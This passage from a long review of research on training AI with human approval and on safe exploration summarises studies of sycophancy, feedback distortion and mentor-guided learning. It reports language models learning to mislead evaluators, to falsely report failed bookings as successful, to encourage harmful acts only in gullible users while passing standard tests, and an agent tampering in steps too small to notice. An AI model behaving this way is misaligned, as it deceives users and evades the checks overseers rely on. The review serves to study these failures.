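They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the original pattern. They also reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

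In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that shortened inputs are common in RLHF, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the models learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training still stands, but the critique changes its likely explanation for the reading task. A reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme case of the partially informed rater that Lang and colleagues studied, so the experiment shows more about training with a badly informed judge than about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user approval.

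The programming result is less affected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose the two easy tests to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

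## Evidence from AI systems trained on human approval

When a company trains an AI system to win approval, people's ratings serve both as evidence of what they want and as the score that training tries to raise. Even without the second use, a rating is less direct evidence than it seems, because it can depend on how the system behaved before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which people recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same safe but slow route. On average, people rated the first step of that route 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking this route,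 and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

The participants seem to have rated the dog's progress. MacGlashan and colleagues compare such ratings to the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

where Q is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of behaving as the learner usually does. If three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, the middle route has an advantage of +1 for a dog that usually takes the worst route and −1 for a dog that usually takes the best. The formula fits only roughly, because it predicts a rating of zero for a dog that repeats its usual route, and those dogs got the lowest ratings of all.

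A learner that treats ratings as fixed values of actions would wrongly infer that these trainers had changed their minds. The ratings are useful to a learner that models them as dependent on its own past behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used an algorithm based on this idea to teach a robot five behaviours.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when some users reward harmful behaviour. Other language models simulated all the users and produced their ratings. After each round of conversations, training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

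| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking | A booking that seemed to have succeeded | Report failed bookings as successful, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice | Replies that followed a good experience with something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that users went ahead |
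| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model had already been through safety training, and at first it rarely behaved harmfully except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model was planning at most two steps ahead. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse.

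Not everyone in a real therapy conversation would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated patients into a susceptible group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of patients were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

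A simple calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose that susceptible patients score harmful advice at 1 and sound advice at −1, and that the others do the reverse. If 2% are susceptible, a model that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, for an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart can average 1 by giving harmful advice only to the susceptible patients. The gain is small, but it requires no loss elsewhere, so training continues to favor this behavior.

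Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. When 2% of patients were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. Both tests measure behaviour with a general population of users, most of whom the model treated well.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give its developers false confidence. The second was to use another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped reporting false successes and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether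 they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Similarly, the agent trained with the detector in the REALab simulator learned to tamper in steps too small to notice.

The experiment shows how ratings like these affect a model during training, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that at least a small minority would. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator judging its answer. A chatbot that remembers its users, by contrast, has a great deal of information about the people who rate it.

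### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added this kind of feedback to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model, which reached all users on 25 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

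OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The explanation is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and the company published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

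The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

In the trial, OpenAI judged the model by thumbs ratings, comparisons and usage, much the same kind of evidence that had helped train it. If flattery raises ratings during training, it will also raise them in the trial. The testers came closest to providing an independent measurement, because they judged the model against written principles. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

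OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same events, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob and the conspiracy theories, a longer horizon can also give a system an incentive to change people until they are satisfied.

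### How much approval training contributes

Sycophancy may begin before anyone rates an answer. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that people prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three families of open models. Its three tests checked whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and whether it is too quick to validate people who ask for personal advice.

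Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. On the test with objections, preference training made two of the three families less sycophantic.

This is good evidence against the simple account that training on preferences turns an honest model into a flatterer. It is less informative about the GPT-4o update, because these models learned from fixed, published datasets rather than from their own users' latest reactions. Approval can also affect the earlier stages of training, because OpenAI takes some of its example answers from existing models, and a new model may imitate flattery that an older one learned from ratings.

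### How companies use approval now

According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers now often train models partly on examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central. Companies vary in how directly they use their customers' reactions.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging answers were. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, including emojis and written complaints, but found this data noisy even after heavy filtering. It ended up using only predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue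 the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions helped to select answers for the model to imitate. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

Using reactions only to select examples probably puts less pressure on a model to seek approval than rewarding it for every predicted thumbs-up. But Meta also tested new versions on live users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how deeply people engaged. Choosing versions by engagement favours whatever keeps people talking, whether they enjoy the chatbot or have come to depend on it.

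### What Claude's users approve of

In an observational study, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for signs of harmful dependence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values.

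A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
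| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with below 1% of those about software. The AI most often distorted users' beliefs by validating something they already suspected, such as a plot against them, and rarely by inventing something outright.

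The prevalence figures are rough. The classifier came within one grade of human raters more than 95% of the time, but by this measure a "moderate" conversation graded as "severe" still counts as a match. With findings this rare, even a few errors per thousand conversations could change the totals considerably. The study also probably missed some real harm, because people who come to regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

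Sharma and colleagues applied the same grades to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had adopted distorted beliefs still gave more approval than average. Those who had acted against their values, or taken on judgements that weren't their own, gave much less, and many of them had expressed regret.

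Approval therefore seems to fall when people notice the harm. A system trained on these ratings might learn to stop writing messages that users regret, but it would also learn to keep confirming their false beliefs.

The comparison can't show that disempowerment caused the approval. People who want validation may give high ratings whatever they hear, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation.

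Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers are more helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model didn't show the bias found in users' ratings but didn't correct for it either.

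### Experiments on flattering advice

Randomised experiments provide better evidence of what flattery does to people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how often AI models flatter people. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

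In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who were endorsed were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair, so asking people whether a system is honest may not reveal that it flatters them.

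In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same answers, attributed either to a person or to an AI. Participants trusted the answers less when they were attributed to an AI, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so part of the difference may come from critical answers making people doubt themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their main experiment, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or discussed personal problems with one every other day for three weeks. The flattering chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation didn't increase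 how much they blamed the other person in a conflict.

However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral answer as implicit approval. Comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one may therefore understate the effect of flattery, while comparing it with a critical one may overstate the effect.

In the three-week experiment, the flattering chatbot did affect people's relationships. Its users still leaned towards friends and family over the chatbot for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. If the shift towards the chatbot continued, they might turn less often to the people who could tell them it was wrong.

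Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A single vote for the better chatbot combines rapport and objectivity, so a learner could ask about each separately. In another of their experiments, people rated flattering and neutral chatbots about equally for practical advice and new perspectives, but rated the flattering one higher for emotional support. Separate questions would only partly solve the problem, because Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the flattering answers were better overall.

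### When a system's behaviour determines who rates it

A system can also distort the feedback it learns from without changing anyone, if its behaviour affects who uses it and therefore who rates it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine et al., 2026) starts from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they could earn money for accurate answers.

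Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback built from opinion surveys. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of 160 new questions that strongly divide the parties, depending on the type of model. In all 15 runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

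The audiences and training were deliberately extreme. With gentler training, two of the model types differed on only 3 to 4% of questions. Some disagreement would also arise by chance, and the main experiment did not measure how much because it included no pairs trained on the same audience. A smaller test suggests that chance explains little of the disagreement. When both models learned from the whole population instead of separate audiences, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8%, though this test used one small model and one run per condition.

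A simulation then combined the two effects. In it, 5,000 users repeatedly choose among four models by political fit, and each model moves towards the average opinion of its own users. Under some settings, small initial differences between the models grow, and their audiences become more divided. The result depends heavily on α, which measures how strongly users respond to political fit. Törnberg and colleagues estimated it from

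$$g=\tanh(\alpha d)$$

where g is the gap between the parties' choices and d is the political difference that users perceive between models. The first choices in the earlier experiment showed a gap of 10.3 percentage points. This implies an α of about 1 if d is 0.10, but about 2 if d is 0.05. Nobody has measured d, and plausible values include cases where the models drift apart and cases where they don't. Nor has anyone shown that people would choose between models because of the differences this training produced.

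Pooling feedback from all users would largely prevent the models from diverging, but rival companies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to decide how much each group's opinions should count. A single shared model could still give each side the answers that side prefers. In an exploratory test, one model changed its answers to about a fifth of the questions when told which party the user supported.

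### When people stop finding things out

Approval can also become less informative because people know less about what they are judging. The endoscopy studies looked for a loss of skill in individual doctors. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model, not empirical measurements, of the knowledge that a whole community shares.

One of the paper's examples is someone deciding how to invest. The person needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much risk they can accept. Studying the subject provides both. It also adds a little to what everyone else can learn, but the person has no reason to consider that benefit.

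An AI system that recommends a suitable portfolio removes much of an investor's reason to study. Studying less is sensible for each investor, who still gets good advice, but the community's general knowledge then grows more slowly or shrinks. The next investor gains less from studying and so also does less of it. If people cut back readily enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. The personal advice may still be excellent, but people also need general knowledge to decide well. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run.

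Acemoglu and colleagues note that people often recognise their needs and form their preferences while they study. If so, someone who always accepts the recommended portfolio may be unable to tell a system much about what they want. Their model doesn't cover this possibility, because it treats what suits each person as a fact to discover.

The collapse depends on assuming that people can't fully separate learning about the world from learning about their own situation. If AI systems can generate some new knowledge without human effort, general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. The model doesn't show how close any real field is to this point. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that the process may have begun. But activity could also have fallen because AI now handles routine questions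 that never added much to shared knowledge.

In the model, better ways to share what people learn always help. Another remedy is to deliberately make the AI's personal advice less precise, so that people still have a reason to study. A company that trains its AI on human approval would have trouble adopting this remedy, because users would notice the worse advice but not the knowledge it preserves for everyone else.

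## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not undo any changes the update had made to users. Trial and error works well only when people can reverse the errors. Safe exploration means learning by trial while avoiding irreversible mistakes.

Most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning do not cover irreversible mistakes. Under these guarantees, a learner's average regret per step (the reward it misses compared with a better policy) shrinks towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-action example to show why such guarantees need an extra assumption. One action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent cannot tell them apart without trying one, and if it picks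 the wrong one, it cannot recover.

Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone regularly returns it to the start. Others judge the agent only against what it could still achieve after its mistakes. By that measure, an agent permanently stuck where every action is equally bad performs perfectly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how dangerous thorough exploration can be without such assumptions. An agent designed to eventually become optimal in any environment has to keep trying everything. Under a mild condition, every event it could cause, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible.

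### Small risks that add up

A workplace assistant might ask employees about their managers and experiment with more personal questions. An employee who discovers that a private answer has reached the manager may from then on say that everything is fine. If each experiment has a 5% chance of permanently ending honest feedback, the chance of losing it within n experiments is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after ten and 92% after fifty.

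| Risk per experiment | Loss within 10 | Loss within 50 | Loss within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that each experiment carries a separate risk. If 5% of employees stop being honest after the first personal question and the others don't mind such questions, the chance that any one employee stops being honest stays at 5% however many questions follow. Real people probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

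A low average error rate offers little protection when a single mistake can do permanent damage. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is wrong only 1% of the time. But if each mistake has a 5% chance of ending honest feedback, the chance that the feedback stays honest through all 100 is about 0.6%. The loss may also be hard to notice. A helicopter crash is obvious, but the employee keeps answering after they stop being honest, and the assistant may take their new cheerfulness as a sign that its experiments are working.

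### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, propose that an agent should explore only in ways that leave it a good chance of getting home. They compare this to a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely by switching off the engine. The agent follows an exploration policy π_o until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time T, then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if some return policy satisfies

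$$\Pr(\text{agent gets back to its home state}\mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r)\ \ge\ \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

Simpler definitions fail. Designers can't divide actions into safe and unsafe ones, because an action may be safe once but not when the agent repeats it. An employee might accept a personal question once a year but not every morning. It also isn't enough that a way to recover always exists, because the agent has to know what it is. If an offended employee would forgive only one of two responses, an apology or a tactful silence, and the wrong one would end the relationship, an assistant that doesn't know which to choose has only an even chance of repairing it.

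Averaging over the possibilities can also mislead an agent. Suppose apologies either always work on this employee or never do, with equal odds. An agent that plans as if each apology had an independent 50% chance of success would calculate a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten apologies works, but the true chance is 50%.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is computationally hard. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a maze. The puzzle is to determine whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every one of a set of conditions is satisfied. In the maze, each passage opens only if a particular variable has the right value, and the agent considers all settings equally likely. The agent has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could always determine whether a safe policy exists would also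 solve every such puzzle. The safety problem is therefore NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all large cases of such problems in a reasonable time.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans with a single averaged model of the world, but pays a penalty for each step whose outcome probabilities it doesn't know:

$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\min(0,\ P_{s,a,s'}-\bar P_{s,a,s'})\big]$$

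Here P is the true but unknown chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and P̄ is its average under the agent's beliefs. If a path home is open with probability p and blocked otherwise, the penalty for trying it is −2p(1 − p). A path that is open with 80% probability counts as a 60% chance of return. The calculation never overstates the chance of return, so every policy that passes is safe by the original definition, although some safe policies fail.

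The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the condition. It takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a map of two square kilometres of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
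|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used averaged probabilities without the penalty did just as badly, even with a requirement of 98%. But the rover learned most when it was allowed up to a 30% chance of never getting back. Limiting the risk of each trip also doesn't limit the total risk. If fifty separate trips each have a 98% chance of return, the chance of getting stuck on at least one of them is 64%.

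*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from a set of states that designers know to be safe. It adds a new state only if the worst plausible safety value of a state already in the set, minus an allowance for the distance between the two, is above a threshold. The agent then stays safe throughout the run with a probability the designers choose in advance.

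These methods depend on information that is easier to get about terrain than about people. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for an agent to learn about actions before trying them. The rover can do this by measuring slopes from a distance, but the assistant has no similar way to learn which question will destroy an employee's trust. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) lets a robot follow its normal policy only while a learned estimate of its chance of return is high enough. An oracle labels the states from which there is no escape, but nobody could supply such labels for conversations.

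Designers would also have to define home. A person never returns to exactly the same state of mind, so home would have to include every condition in which the person answers honestly. The assistant would then need a reliable test of honesty to know whether it had returned. Even an agent that returns home can do harm on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, a 2016 follow-up that also used Martian terrain, found that an agent has to consider both its chance of return and the safety of each state it visits.

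### Asking instead of trying

An agent can avoid some dangerous experiments by asking someone who already knows what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call this person a mentor. When the agent asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation. The payoff μ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, as in the calculation for the workplace assistant. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

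$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where x_t is the situation at step t, π^m is the mentor's policy and y_t is the agent's action. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Access to a mentor does not by itself prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. Suppose an agent faces a million situations, 100 of each of 10,000 types, and each type has its own correct action. If the agent asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess the action for at least 9,000 types and gets about half of them wrong, which leads to about 450,000 mistakes. Even if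 each mistake has only a 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe, the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding it.

Their algorithm works when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn:

1. The agent keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It sometimes asks a question at random, then reduces the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong answer.
2. When it isn't asking such a question, it draws a policy from the list, with probability proportional to its weight, and checks which action that policy recommends.
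3. It looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one that is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

The first step limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the last limits how dangerous each one can be. This requires an assumption called local generalisation, which means that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

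$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should suit a 3.1 mm spot. The constant L limits how quickly the advice becomes dangerous as a situation differs more from the original one. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that the agent knows in advance and has a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be somewhat random.

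Let T be the number of steps and n the number of features that describe a situation. The algorithm's regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, so its extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as T grows. The number of questions grows slightly more slowly than T, roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper extends the method to an agent that must also earn reward in an MDP that is never reset. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and goes through a separate series of events, so an agent that ends up in Hell doesn't count as successful. Plaut and colleagues proved that any algorithm with the catastrophe guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the guarantee holds for every suitable definition of catastrophe at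 once. The agent is therefore about as likely as the mentor to end up in any given set of states, including good ones.

The number of questions in the improved algorithm grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table evaluates both formulas at a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, so its figures illustrate how the bounds grow but don't predict what a real system would need.

| Features describing a situation | Steps with a question, 2024 bound | Steps with a question, 2025 bound |
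|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With ten features, the newer bound falls to 10% only after the agent has taken about 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear when n is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions. The agent must also see the whole state of the world and judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which remains an open problem. This is especially hard with people, because two conversations that look almost the same to a system can feel completely different to the person involved.

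### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, don't require the agent to measure similarity. Their agent considers many possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of them:

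$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here M^β is that set of models, and V is the expected future reward of policy π in model ν. (This β measures pessimism and has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient in the Boltzmann model.)

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

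Cohen and Hutter also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad. For any such event, some world-model matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this model, so if β is high enough, the model stays in the set. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

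For a given event E, the probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the probability the agent gives the true model at the start, and c_E is the initial probability of the imagined model divided by w(μ). If w(μ) is 1% and c_E is 0.1, guaranteeing 95% protection requires β to be 99.995%. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the starting probability of the true model and make the requirement less extreme.

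The agent can favor an action more than its mentor does. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. This is an improvement in the example, but the same tendency could cause trouble with people. Although pessimism discourages the agent from asking a question its mentor would never ask, the agent could start routinely asking one that its mentor asks only occasionally.

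A program must also be able to recognise the event from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. The theorem could cover a type of question that destroys trust, but not the loss of trust itself if the record doesn't show it. Running the agent with a realistic range of models would also take too much computation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a 2026 paper, cites this work and a 2026 follow-up by Ebtekar and Cohen as ways to use the uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have about new actions.

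### When asking is the risk

Plaut and colleagues use examples such as a human doctor who supervises an AI surgeon. The AI's mistakes harm the patient, but the doctor can still give good advice. In value learning, the person who can be harmed is often also the mentor who advises the agent, so an experiment that ends that person's honest feedback also leaves the agent without its mentor.

The 2025 guarantee doesn't cover this case. In its model, the mentor's policy is fixed from the start, and the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action but not on whether the agent asked a question. Including the mentor's tiredness in the state wouldn't be enough, because questions still wouldn't affect it in the model, though they do in real life.

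A falling rate of questions doesn't solve this problem, because the total still grows without limit. With a single feature and a million steps, the 2025 bound allows the agent about 32,000 questions to help it avoid dangerous actions. If each question itself has a 0.01% chance of permanently ending honest feedback, the chance of losing that feedback is about 96%.

Cohen and Hutter's model is more flexible because it allows the mentor's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier requests for help. But the agent only has to do as well as the mentor would from that point on, so if its questions have worn the mentor out, it is held to a lower standard. The theorem about new events also excludes steps on which the mentor acts, which are the steps on which asking could do harm.

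The mentor may also know less than the method requires. Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who would never wander into a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. It is therefore safer for mentors to choose actions themselves than to approve an agent's unfamiliar plans. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

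### How often to ask

Research on when an AI system should refer a decision to a human expert has begun to account for how referrals affect the expert's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled in a session, so each referral affects the next. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the person warms up, and can then fall towards 50%. The system learns which cases are worth the person's limited attention, within upper and lower limits on how many it refers. It was more accurate than earlier methods that made the same number of referrals, but the tests used simulated experts whose accuracy followed fatigue curves of this kind.

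Real people may not follow such a predictable curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of image labels collected online, they found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second. Their system therefore tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. It also beat methods that ignore time, but again the experts were simulated, though some simulations followed the accuracy of real annotators.

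Asking less often gives people time to rest, but it also makes changes in them harder to detect. Mou and colleagues' system can check an expert only on the cases it refers to them, and between referrals it relies on the last result. If it stops referring cases to a tired expert, it gets no direct evidence of whether they have recovered. An assistant that asks about one decision in a hundred, and needs ten answers to detect that its mentor has changed, will make about 1,000 decisions before it detects the change.

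Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does ask some random questions about familiar situations, which could reveal a change in the mentor. But it assumes that the mentor has always followed the same policy, so it would treat an answer the mentor gave while tired as evidence of that policy. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, another 2026 paper, instead describes a learner that can correct an expert's answer after asking for it. How well it can do so depends on how many answers it has already received, so a learner that rarely asks has little evidence of when its expert is wrong.

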